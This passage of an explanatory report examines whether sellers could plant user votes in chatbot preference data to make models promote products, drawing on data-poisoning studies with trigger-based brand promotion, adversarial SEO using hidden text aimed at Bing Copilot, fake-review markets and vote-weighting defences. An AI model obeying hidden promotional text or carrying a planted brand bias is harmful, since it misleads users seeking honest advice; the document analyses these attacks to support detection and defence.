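| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Attacker, for the added pairs | Attacker, for the added pairs | Named the target in most or all top-scoring answers in many tests |
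| Fu and colleagues | Attacker, for the altered winners | Original raters, before the attacker edits the winner | Named the target when the prompt contained a trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | Not the attacker | Attacker, for the reversed votes | The reward model scored the target higher |
| Hahm and colleagues | A model prepared to write better promotional answers | Honest judges | Used the chosen content more often |
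| MIT experiment | The model, guided by the attacker's prompt | Attacker, by thumbs vote | Chose false statements and wrote insecure code |

A group of ordinary users most resembles the attacker in Wu and colleagues, because its members can vote but can't edit answers. But that attacker knows all or part of the dataset and can choose the most useful votes to reverse, while chatbot users see only their own conversations. They can steer those conversations towards a product by asking about it, and the MIT experiment suggests that a prompt can even supply the wording of an answer.

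Users could reproduce more of the attack in *Best-of-Venom* if a developer trained on a public forum, where they can both write replies and vote on them. The Reddit dataset has about nine comparisons per question, so one popular reply can win several of them. However, the researchers put their pairs directly into the dataset. A group on the real site would have to get past its moderators and persuade or outvote its other users.

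Preparing a model like the one in *Alignment Tampering* requires control over a stage of training before users vote on its answers. An employee or a supplier of training data might have that control, but an ordinary voter would not. Platform operators have even more access. For example, *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training service that secretly finds its customers' comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses them.

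These experiments show that preference data can teach a model to name a brand, but not how many ordinary votes that would take. None of them tests the case that matters most to a seller, in which real users vote on a chatbot's own product recommendations and their votes are mixed with honest votes on the same questions.

### Why a brand mention is hard to spot

A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time has little reason to object to a brand name. If someone asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, a good answer will usually name a brand. To object, the reviewer would have to know which product the answer should have recommended, and often several are reasonable.

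Automatic quality scores don't help much either. Fu and colleagues scored their altered answers with an independent reward model. Answers with Starbucks added averaged 60.4 points, against 59.1 for the originals, and answers with Tesla added averaged 59.5, against 60.6. Some of the altered answers would still look odd to a person. One answer to a question about comfortable trousers for boys suggests a pair like those Trump might wear on a casual day.

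Safety filters are not designed to catch this kind of manipulation. When the researchers used a safety model to screen answers in a related attack, which made models less helpful, the screening made almost no difference. Training Llama 3 8B on only the 10% of the data with the highest instruction-following scores reduced that attack's effect from 48 points to 8. The researchers did not test this second filter against brand mentions, and a well-written recommendation might pass it.

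### Comparing mentions before and after training

A brand mention can look normal in one answer but suspicious when it appears in thousands, so counting mentions is a better test than reading individual answers. Fu and colleagues trained each model once on the original data and once with the altered pairs, keeping everything else the same. They then counted the names in each version's answers to 8,552 test prompts, adding the trigger to the prompts for the version trained with the altered pairs.

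| Model | Name | Answers with the name, clean training | Answers with the name, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Tesla | 5 | 485 |
| Llama 3 8B | Starbucks | 1 | 1,223 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Tesla | 2 | 5,546 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Starbucks | 0 | 8,340 |

A company could run the same comparison before each release by asking the old and new versions of its model a fixed set of shopping questions. It would count how often each brand appears, how often it comes first and how often the answer praises it. Sentiment needs its own count because a mention doesn't always favor the brand. When Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla in the experiment, a classifier rated 46% of the answers positive and 13% negative.

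The old version is an imperfect baseline, since the new model may differ for other reasons, such as training data that covers newer products. Comparing the new model with one trained the same way but without the user votes would isolate the votes' effect. Training that extra model costs more, so a company might do it only if the comparison with the old version showed a difference.

The test needs enough answers to detect the change. Suppose a brand comes first in 10% of answers and planted votes raise this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a company needs about 700 answers from each version. If it checks 500 brands, it needs about 1,950 from each, because it must use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. These figures assume that each answer is to a different question, since asking one question 1,950 times would mostly measure how often the brand comes first for that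 question.

First recommendations also have to be counted separately for each type of product. Suppose a brand's share of first recommendations rises from 10% to 69% on questions about vacuum cleaners, and one question in 10,000 is about them. The share of all answers that recommend the brand first would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A fixed set of questions can also miss promotion that depends on a trigger, as most of it did in *POISONBENCH*. Repeating the count on a sample of real users' questions would help if those users were likely to type the trigger.

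Before training on votes, companies can check whether a brand appears much more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. In the original Anthropic data, Tesla appeared in 56 preferred answers and 53 rejected ones, and Starbucks in 38 and 32. After the researchers altered 3% of the pairs to include Starbucks, more than 4,800 preferred answers contained the name, while the number of rejected answers containing it stayed about the same. For thumbs votes, a company could compare how often users approve of answers with and without the brand for the same type of question.

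A large imbalance may just mean that people like the product. To find out, the company can check which accounts cast the votes, then retrain the model without any suspicious votes. Removing the brand from the finished model is riskier. One method that Fu and colleagues tested cut Llama 3 8B's mentions of Trump from 7,397 to zero, fewer than the clean model's 36.

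## Search clicks and paid reviews: how sellers already manipulate crowd ratings

In all the experiments so far, researchers acted as the dishonest voters. Older rating systems are a better guide to whether real sellers would manipulate votes, because sellers have had a reason to manipulate those systems for years. Google has used people's clicks to rank web pages since about 2005, and star ratings on Amazon influence which products shoppers see and buy.

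### How Google counts clicks

Much of what the public knows about Google's use of clicks comes from the US government's antitrust case against the company. In October 2023, Google engineer Pandu Nayak testified about Navboost, one of the company's core ranking systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Navboost stores which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months. Until 2017 it kept 18 months of clicks.

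When someone searches, Google retrieves tens of thousands of matching pages from its index. Navboost and other signals reduce these to several hundred, and machine-learning systems then help rank them. Nayak said repeatedly that Navboost was only one factor, partly because many pages have no clicks. Google also uses clicks to test ranking changes. It mixes the results of two versions in one list and sees which version's results people click more.

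Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) quotes a former Google engineer, Eric Lehman, who called Navboost "just a big table". The table lists how many clicks each page received for each query. It also divides these counts by location and device type, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit with notes from a call between Nayak, an outside expert and Google's lawyers.

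Manipulation is easier to undo in a table of clicks than in a trained model. If Google discovers fake clicks, it can subtract them and recalculate the ranking, and any it misses expire after 13 months. Once a company has trained a chatbot on fake votes, their influence is spread across its parameters, so the company may have to retrain the model to remove it.

### Why Google doesn't simply predict clicks

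According to Nayak's notes, Google avoids simply training its ranking models to predict clicks because clicks are "easily manipulated" and are a poor measure of whether the user had a good experience. Meta, by contrast, trained P[Love] to predict hearts. The notes are not sworn testimony, and Google had a reason to play down the value of clicks, since it was then in a dispute over remedies that could reveal how its ranking worked.

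Clicks can mislead even when no one is manipulating them. An early Google signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. But people tend to click the link at the top, so the signal favored links that were already there. A Google engineer later developed a version that took position into account.

The public notes don't include the formula. A simple correction would divide a link's clicks by the number an average link receives in the same position. In this invented example, Google has shown each link 1,000 times.

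| Position | Average clicks in that position | This link's clicks | Corrected score | Corrected score with 60 fake clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 150 | 180 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The correction shows that people like the second link more than its position would suggest. But it also makes fake clicks much more powerful at the bottom of the page, where a seller who wants to move up is likely to be, so correcting for a bias in honest users' clicks can make manipulation easier.

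Google also uses logarithms when it combines many of its raw signals, though it is unclear from the notes whether this applies to Navboost. If it does, each additional click would count for less as the total grew. Twenty fake clicks would raise the logarithm by 1.10 for a page with 10 clicks, but by only 0.002 for a page with 10,000. As with votes, rare queries would be the easiest to manipulate.

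Some services offer to click on a customer's search results for a fee, but their advertising doesn't prove that the clicks work. Google's concern about manipulation shows that it expects such attempts, but Nayak's notes don't include the number of fake clicks, their price or their success rate. Outsiders can't easily measure this trade because clicks leave no public record. Reviews are public, so researchers have studied the market for paid reviews in detail.

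### How sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The groups were easy to find. On an average day in 2020, the researchers counted about 23 of them, with around 16,000 members each, although some people belonged to several.

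A seller typically asks group members to buy the product and give it five stars, then refunds the price once the review appears. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. The recruits are real people in the United States with a history of reviews, so a check for bots would not flag their accounts. Because they buy the product, Amazon labels their reviews as verified purchases.

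The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them in the groups, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have raised some of those ratings. Sellers began recruiting reviewers in a product's first week on Amazon in only 17 cases. Almost none of the products came from well-known brands, which planted votes would probably help most.

He and colleagues also calculated how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. If the seller pays no commission, the number is

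$$\text{break-even sales} = \frac{1 - \lambda + \tau + f + c}{\lambda - c}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs, $\tau$ the sales tax rate, $f$ the PayPal fee and $c$ Amazon's share of each sale. With the values they use for many products (6.56%, 2.9% and 8%), the result depends only on $\lambda$.

If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19 and each additional sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 sales. Fake reviews are therefore more profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price, which often means lower quality.

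### What the reviews achieved

In the first two weeks of a campaign, a product's average rating rose by 0.11 stars relative to competing products. The number of reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Most of the gain in ratings disappeared within a month.

Sales fell after the campaigns ended, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when they began recruiting reviewers, more than 20% of new ratings were one star two months after the campaign, which suggests that many buyers felt misled. But the products kept most of their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months.

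The reviews accounted for only part of the increase in sales, because many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's large purge of reviews in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around that time, and so gained little from recruiting, with 1,307 whose sellers had started earlier or later.

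The result was a clear improvement in sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by sales, in which a lower number is better. However, the paper by He and colleagues overstates the improvement. It reports a 45.5% reduction in the rank number, but its estimate is a change of -0.375 in the logarithm of rank, which is a 31% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 45%. A 31% reduction in the rank number also doesn't mean that sales rose by 31%.

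The purge coincided with the start of the COVID-19 lockdowns, which changed what people bought, so the researchers adjusted for shocks that affected all products in a given week. They also repeated the comparison as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier, then four weeks later, and found no difference between the groups either time. Their evidence is good, though it relies on only 74 products for comparison.

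### How long the reviews lasted

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. This is not the share of fake reviews it caught, because the products also had honest reviews and Amazon may have blocked other fakes before they appeared.

Reviews were usually deleted too late to stop sellers from benefiting. Deleted reviews had stayed up for a median of 53 days and an average of more than 100, while half of the Facebook campaigns lasted six days or less.

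Deletions in the March purge were concentrated among particular reviewers rather than particular products. Amazon seems to have identified people whose reviews looked suspicious taken together, even though each might have passed on its own. Deleted reviews were longer than the others and had more photos.

A planted vote has no effect until an AI company trains on it, whereas a fake review influences shoppers as soon as it appears. The company could therefore use the same delay, holding votes for two months and looking for accounts that act together before training on any of them. Cursor can't wait that long if its programming model is to learn from users' reactions within five hours.

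### Whether the FTC's rule covers votes

Buying fake reviews is illegal in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, has had a specific rule against it since October 2024. Under the rule, whose text accompanies the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

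The rule defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business published on a website or platform dedicated at least partly to "receiving and displaying such evaluations". A rating counts as a review even if it has no text.

A thumbs vote on a chatbot's answer probably doesn't meet this definition. The user is evaluating the answer, or perhaps the chatbot, rather than the vacuum cleaner it recommends. Even if a court considered the vote an evaluation of the chatbot as a service, the definition covers only published reviews, and the AI company doesn't publish the vote. "Better than Google" votes aren't published either, unless the company displays them.

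The rule also prohibits buying and selling fake likes and followers, but this ban covers only measures that the public uses to judge someone's influence on social media, which excludes private votes on AI answers.

Public votes come closer to being published ratings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search Tests Voting On Search Results* (2024) reports that Bing appeared to be testing up and down votes on individual search results, with percentages everyone could see. The reporter relied on other people's screenshots and could not reproduce the feature. If a seller planted votes on a result for its own shop, one could at least argue that the votes were published ratings of a business. An AI company that bought votes for its own model on a public ranking would face a similar argument. No court is known to have decided either question.

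The FTC could still act without the rule. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in general, and a secret campaign to bias product recommendations might qualify. But The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the rule allows the agency to go straight to federal court and seek penalties. A case under Section 5 alone would probably be a weaker deterrent.

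### How the FTC has enforced the rule

For more than a year the FTC brought no public case under the rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies that it did not name. Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2025) reports that on the same day the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate reviews. The FTC said that the original complaint had failed to show a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

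The first known cases followed in 2026. In April, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helps children grow taller. The FTC accused them of offering incentives for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones. In May, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which had allegedly advertised repair businesses that did not exist and posted five-star reviews for them. According to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026), the plaintiffs are seeking civil penalties.

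The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two more FTC cases from October. Digital Forensics allegedly took at least $60 million from victims of sexual blackmail for help it did not provide, and the FTC accuses it of paying people, including rideshare drivers, to write fake reviews. The FTC accuses GovAssist of posing as a government passport service and citing fabricated reviews. It used only Section 5 against GovAssist because the complaint does not identify who wrote or bought the reviews.

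All four lawsuits and settlements involve allegations of deception that go well beyond paid reviews. They aren't evidence that an otherwise ordinary seller faces a high risk of punishment for a few dozen paid reviews, and none concerns votes on AI answers. The GovAssist case also suggests that any ban on planted votes would be hard to enforce, because the authorities would have to trace the votes to whoever organised them and only the AI company has the data.

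### Publishing text for AI search tools

A seller who wants an AI product to recommend a vacuum cleaner doesn't have to manipulate user votes. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so the seller can publish text for them to find.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested whether hidden text on web pages could change which products Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search tool, recommends. They created pages for fictitious cameras and asked Copilot to choose between these and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Copilot recommended the fictitious camera 34.0% of the time. After they added hidden text aimed at the AI, this rose to 59.4%. The rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%, which was possible because Copilot could recommend more than one camera.

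The researchers had to tell Copilot to look at their website because it did not rank highly enough to appear otherwise. A real seller would first have to get its page into the search results. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the same text may no longer work.

They also found, in a test with four competing products, that each seller gained by manipulating the tool, whatever the others did. But when several did so, the products as a group were recommended less often than if nobody had.

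Real companies have started trying something similar. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of secretly promoting their products there. The moderators believed the sellers wanted chatbots to pick up the posts, and banned new posts about either type of product. This is evidence that sellers are trying to influence AI answers, although it comes from the moderators and doesn't show whether the answers changed. If an AI developer later trains on the forum, the same posts could also affect a model that doesn't search the web.

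### What a seller would choose

The table compares planted votes with the two alternatives for which there is evidence.

| | Planted votes | Published text | Paid Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Perhaps a few dollars per vote, for an unknown number of votes | Writing the text and getting it into search results | About $19 each for the $25 product above |
| Delay | Until the company trains and releases a new version | Until the search tool finds the text | Days to weeks |
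| Certainty | Unknown | Strong in a test, but tools have changed since | A measured improvement in sales rank |
| Can the seller check the result? | Only with difficulty | Yes, by asking the AI | Yes, reviews and sales rank are public |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Rarely | Often, because the text is public | Sometimes |

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The 200 planted votes in the MIT experiment would cost $1,248 at $6.24 each, the average commission in the Facebook groups. A seller who earns $8 per sale would need 156 additional sales to recover that. The price might be much lower, since a vote takes seconds and nobody has to buy a product.

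The campaign might also fail, which raises the number of sales a success must produce. A real seller would not know the probabilities, and the ones used here are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the votes pass the company's filter, a 50% chance that the company then trains on them, and a 20% chance that the training makes the model recommend the product noticeably more often. The campaign then has a 5% chance of success, and a successful one would have to produce 3,120 additional sales for the attempt to be worthwhile on average.

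Paying for votes is also harder to organise than paying for reviews. In the Facebook groups, sellers can check the published review before they refund the buyer. Votes are private, so a seller can't be sure that the people they hired voted as agreed. Even if the next version of the chatbot recommends the product more, the seller can't tell whether the votes caused it. A seller who publishes text to influence the AI can ask it the same question the next day and adjust the text if the answer hasn't changed.

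Votes have some advantages over published text for a seller. They can affect a model that answers without searching the web, and a recommendation learned in training might survive after search tools get good at ignoring promotional text. Competitors and journalists also can't see suspicious votes the way they can read a suspicious web page. A seller that already uses published text might therefore add votes, especially if its own employees can cast them and it doesn't need to pay strangers.

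### The absence of known cases

No known news report, lawsuit or company statement up to November 2026 documents a campaign that planted votes in an AI product to promote goods. The Reddit case is the closest, but it involved text rather than votes.

One explanation is that the attack isn't profitable. Sellers have faster methods whose results they can see, and small brands would gain the least from votes. A large market for votes would also need somewhere to recruit people. The groups that traded in Amazon reviews were easy to find, so someone would probably have noticed a vote market of similar size by now.

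The other explanation is that outsiders can't see the manipulation. He and colleagues could study fake reviews because the recruiting, the reviews and Amazon's deletions were all visible. Neither votes nor the filters that remove them are public. AI companies have the records, but they have little reason to announce that someone has manipulated their products.

The absence of known cases is stronger evidence if campaigns are easy to discover. If each campaign had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that 20 campaigns all remained secret, and a 0.6% chance that 100 did. The absence of cases would then be good evidence against a large trade in votes, but little evidence against a handful of companies using their own staff. If the chance of discovery were only 0.5%, there would be a 61% chance that 100 campaigns all remained secret.

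The first explanation seems more likely for now, mainly because published text is much easier to use and sellers are already using it. That could change if search tools filtered out such text, or if an AI company announced that it was training on product votes within hours of receiving them, which would let sellers see results quickly. AI companies could settle much of the question by publishing how many votes on product recommendations they reject and how often the rejected votes favour the same brand.

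## Community Notes and other rules that limit what planted votes can do

Filters are meant to find and remove dishonest voters. A company can also change how it counts votes, so that a group gains less from acting together even if nobody detects the coordination. Community Notes, on the social network X, uses this approach on a large scale. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study how well the system resists manipulation.

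Users of X write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other support it, an approach called bridging. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

### How the formula discounts one-sided support

An early version, called Birdwatch, required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", which one large group could supply on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that replaced this rule. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

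$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| $i_u$ | How lenient this user is |
| $i_n$ | How helpful the note is, apart from the other terms |
| $f_u f_n$ | How well the user's viewpoint matches the note's |

Both $f_u$ and $f_n$ are positions on a single scale with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the system learns whichever viewpoints best account for the differences in how people vote. It isn't given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

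X fits all the terms together by minimising the prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each term. The penalty is five times as large for $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ as for the viewpoints (0.15 versus 0.03), so the fit attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. X publishes a note only if $i_n$, the part of its approval that viewpoints don't explain, reaches 0.40. It also withholds notes whose $f_n$ is more than 0.5 from the middle. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and 0.40 threshold as the 2022 paper.

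In this invented example, $\mu$ is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either 0.5 or -0.5. If 20 raters from one side all call a note helpful, its $i_n$ is 0.35, and hundreds more from that side would not raise it to 0.40. If 10 raters from each side call the note helpful, its $i_n$ is 0.72. If one side approves the note and the other rejects it, its $i_n$ is 0.29.

This is like plotting each rating against the rater's viewpoint and drawing the best straight line through the points. The slope is $f_n$, and the line's height in the middle of the scale determines $i_n$. When all the supporters are on one side, a steep line fits their ratings about as well as a high, flat one, and the steep line incurs a smaller penalty.

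The formula chose better notes than the 84% rule. In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw its notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the old rule. The team had used that survey to choose the algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect, and a later survey found a 26% reduction. But the threshold is strict, and by January 2025 only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had qualified for publication.

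### How well it resists coordinated raters

Community Notes estimates a user's viewpoint entirely from their past ratings, so a group can make its accounts look as if they disagree with each other. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus*, using simulations on X's real data. They simulated 100 accounts with 100 ratings each, and the accounts acquired viewpoints spread between -0.4 and 0.4. They then calculated how many unpublished notes could be pushed to publication with fewer than ten planted ratings.

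| Notes with a score below | Accounts between -0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between -1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes the wider range of viewpoints found among real users, which the simulated accounts did not reach. Planted ratings almost never moved bad notes, but they easily moved notes just short of the threshold. The researchers estimated that moving one note with ten ratings would cost $30.50, nearly all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers.

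They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. This happens when a note's supporters are all on one side and someone even further out on that side rates it low. The low rating tilts the line, which raises its height in the middle.

These results are for the core formula, and X adds other safeguards. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Because of this research, X also began to recalculate each score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, it doesn't publish the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking a random 1% of users would make an attack a hundred times more expensive. That estimate comes from their cost model, and several of them work on Community Notes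 at X.

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because a note needs support from both sides and an attacker only has to remove it from one. In the invented example, 20 "not helpful" ratings from one side would lower the note with unanimous support from 0.72 to just under 0.40. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated this kind of attack with 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters worked together against good notes from one side of the scale, the share of that side's notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. Other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters working together could be enough.

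On X, 5% of raters would be tens of thousands of people. But Truong and colleagues spread their dishonest raters across all the notes, while a real group can concentrate on one. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note "not helpful". The note lost its published status about a day later, though this doesn't prove that the subscribers caused it. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. So people do organise votes when they care about the result and can see it.

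### What bridging would need on product questions

The next table applies the same formula to the product question from the first section, with 20 honest votes (8 of them "better") and 20 planted votes. "Better" counts as 1 and "worse" as 0, the honest voters are split evenly between two sides, and all answers that recommend the product count as one note.

| Planted votes | Score | Reaches 0.40? |
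|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | No |
| 20, all from one side | 0.37 | No |
| 20, split between the sides | 0.46 | Yes |
| 20, with no sides among the voters | 0.46 | Yes |

Bridging helps only if the planted votes come from one side of a lasting disagreement among voters. Even 60 such votes would raise the score only to 0.41, and the limit on $f_n$ would then block the answer. If the voters have no lasting disagreements, the formula does little more than average their votes.

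Buyers of vacuum cleaners may not split into opposing camps. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes formula to 212.9 million ratings from X, with two viewpoint scales per person instead of one. They found separate camps only on the left-right scale, and only among users who had rated at least 50 notes. On the second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, people varied gradually. Notes about scams, cryptocurrency and technology were on average about half as far from the middle of the left-right scale as notes about immigration. Product questions are probably more like the notes about scams, cryptocurrency and technology.

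The formula also needs many people to rate the same thing. Community Notes leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and users who have made fewer than ten. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a company would have to group similar answers. It would also have to link each user's votes over time. Anthropic's policy of separating feedback from user IDs would make that difficult, and compar:IA doesn't have accounts.

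Finally, requiring agreement across groups works only if good advice doesn't depend on what divides them. Loyalty to rival phone brands might meet this condition, since praise from a rival's fans is better evidence of a phone's quality than praise from its own. But people in small flats and people in large houses may both be right about which vacuum cleaner suits them, and requiring both groups to approve every recommendation would discard good advice for each. Adding more viewpoint scales wouldn't necessarily help, since they may pick up differences in taste, such as a preference for humour, as Selvam and colleagues warn.

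Andreou and Sirivianos mention two other proposals from 2026, one that estimates each rater's quality and one that weights raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement with the majority. Both could reduce the influence of careless or disruptive raters, but the patient voters described in the section on BlenderBot 3 would probably still look reliable.

### Correcting for random mistakes

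Other proposals don't use viewpoints and change the training instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each pairwise vote has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round. They replace the ordinary DPO loss with

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

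where the first answer in each bracket is the one the loss treats as preferred. The second term subtracts the expected effect of the reversed votes. Averaged over the random errors, the result equals the loss on correct votes.

For votes on a single pair of answers, this changes an observed share $q$ into $\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. If 80% of people prefer answer A and one vote in five is reversed ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), A receives 68% of the votes, and the formula restores the 80%. The guaranteed limit on the error grows by a factor of $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.7 when one vote in five is reversed and 5 when two in five are. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their method handled noisy preferences better than ordinary DPO on film reviews and on Anthropic's public data.

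The assumption fails for planted votes because they all favour the same side. Random errors can only move a share towards 50%, so no error rate could turn 40% into 70%. If a company applied the correction to the product question with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, it would treat the 70% as 83%, giving the planted votes more influence. An older variant adds the second term instead of subtracting it and leaves out the division. It would lower the 70% to 62%, which still favours the product.

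A company would also have to know $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the value that works best on votes held back from training, but those would include planted votes too.

### Tolerating a limited share of corrupted votes

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) makes a weaker assumption: any vote may be distorted by its own amount, but most are not distorted at all. The distortions can be deliberate, and the method also has a version for DPO. It suits a large dataset in which a few votes conflict with the rest. But on the product question, it could treat the honest "worse" votes as the distorted ones, as an example-based filter could.

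*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an opponent can corrupt up to a fixed share of the comparisons, by reversing votes or altering what people compared. The method learns a range of plausible reward models and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them. The assumption can still hold when attackers coordinate, because it lets the opponent choose which votes to corrupt.

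It is difficult to decide where to set the limit. In the first section's example, the 20 planted votes are only 0.02% of the roughly 100,000 votes in total, but half of the votes on the product question. A guarantee for the whole dataset can therefore hold even if the model answers that question wrongly.

Suppose the company instead assumes that up to 20 of these 40 votes were planted. Since 28 of the 40 are for "better", the 20 honest votes could include anywhere from 8 to 20 for "better", or 40% to 100%. A cautious company would assume 40% and not train on the recommendation. That is the right decision here, but the company would also leave out a recommendation for a new product with 28 genuine supporters.

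### Making dishonest votes pointless

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies strategyproof training methods, in which no voter can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other voters do.

They show that two existing methods fail this test. In one of their examples, answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two voters, while answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total and wins. But if the first voter pretends to dislike the feature that the second one values, A appears to be worth nothing to the first voter. The totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the first voter gets their preferred answer, B, by lying.

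Preventing this completely can greatly reduce the total benefit to voters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ voters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit, which is half with two voters and 2.5% with 40. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want something everyone else dislikes, and both fixed options may be bad. Most real cases would be less extreme.

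One alternative leaves voters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each voter's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and allows for uncertainty by assuming the least favourable plausible values. Under further assumptions about which models are possible, the gain from lying shrinks as each person casts more votes. With enough voters and enough votes from each, the model also approaches the best possible one.

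A median limits the effect of exaggeration, because claiming to love a product a thousand times as much as everyone else moves the median no further than claiming to love it slightly more. It also limits the influence of a small group. If five planted voters join 20 honest ones, the median moves from the middle of the honest voters to the thirteenth, counting up from the least enthusiastic. But 20 planted voters would push it to the most enthusiastic honest voter or beyond. The method also needs many votes from each person, and most chatbot users cast few.

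The guarantee covers one person misreporting, but not a group or someone with 20 accounts. It also applies only to voters who misstate what they want from the model. A seller wants the model to recommend the product, so the seller's votes are honest by the theory's definition.

### Giving some accounts less weight

Simpler rules limit how much each account counts. They depend on who is behind the accounts, as the product question shows.

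| Rule | Share "better" |
|---|---|
| Count every vote | 70% |
| One vote per account, when the seller uses one account | 43% |
| One vote per account, when the seller uses 20 | 70% |
| A tenth of a vote for new accounts, when only the seller's are new | 45% |
| The same rule, when half of the honest voters are also new | 49% |
| The same rule, when none of the seller's accounts are new | 70% |

Limiting each account to one vote stops a single enthusiast from voting repeatedly, but it doesn't stop a seller with 20 accounts. Giving new accounts a tenth of a vote almost restores the honest result of 40%, and a seller would need 200 new accounts to get back to 70%. But it also discounts the votes of honest newcomers, so in the fifth row ten of them together count as much as one established user.

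The seller can also wait. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account with a verified phone number costs $3 a month, so keeping 20 accounts for six months would cost $360. Employees who already use the chatbot would have established accounts at no extra cost. The rule therefore works best against accounts created in a hurry.

### Choosing who votes and what the votes are for

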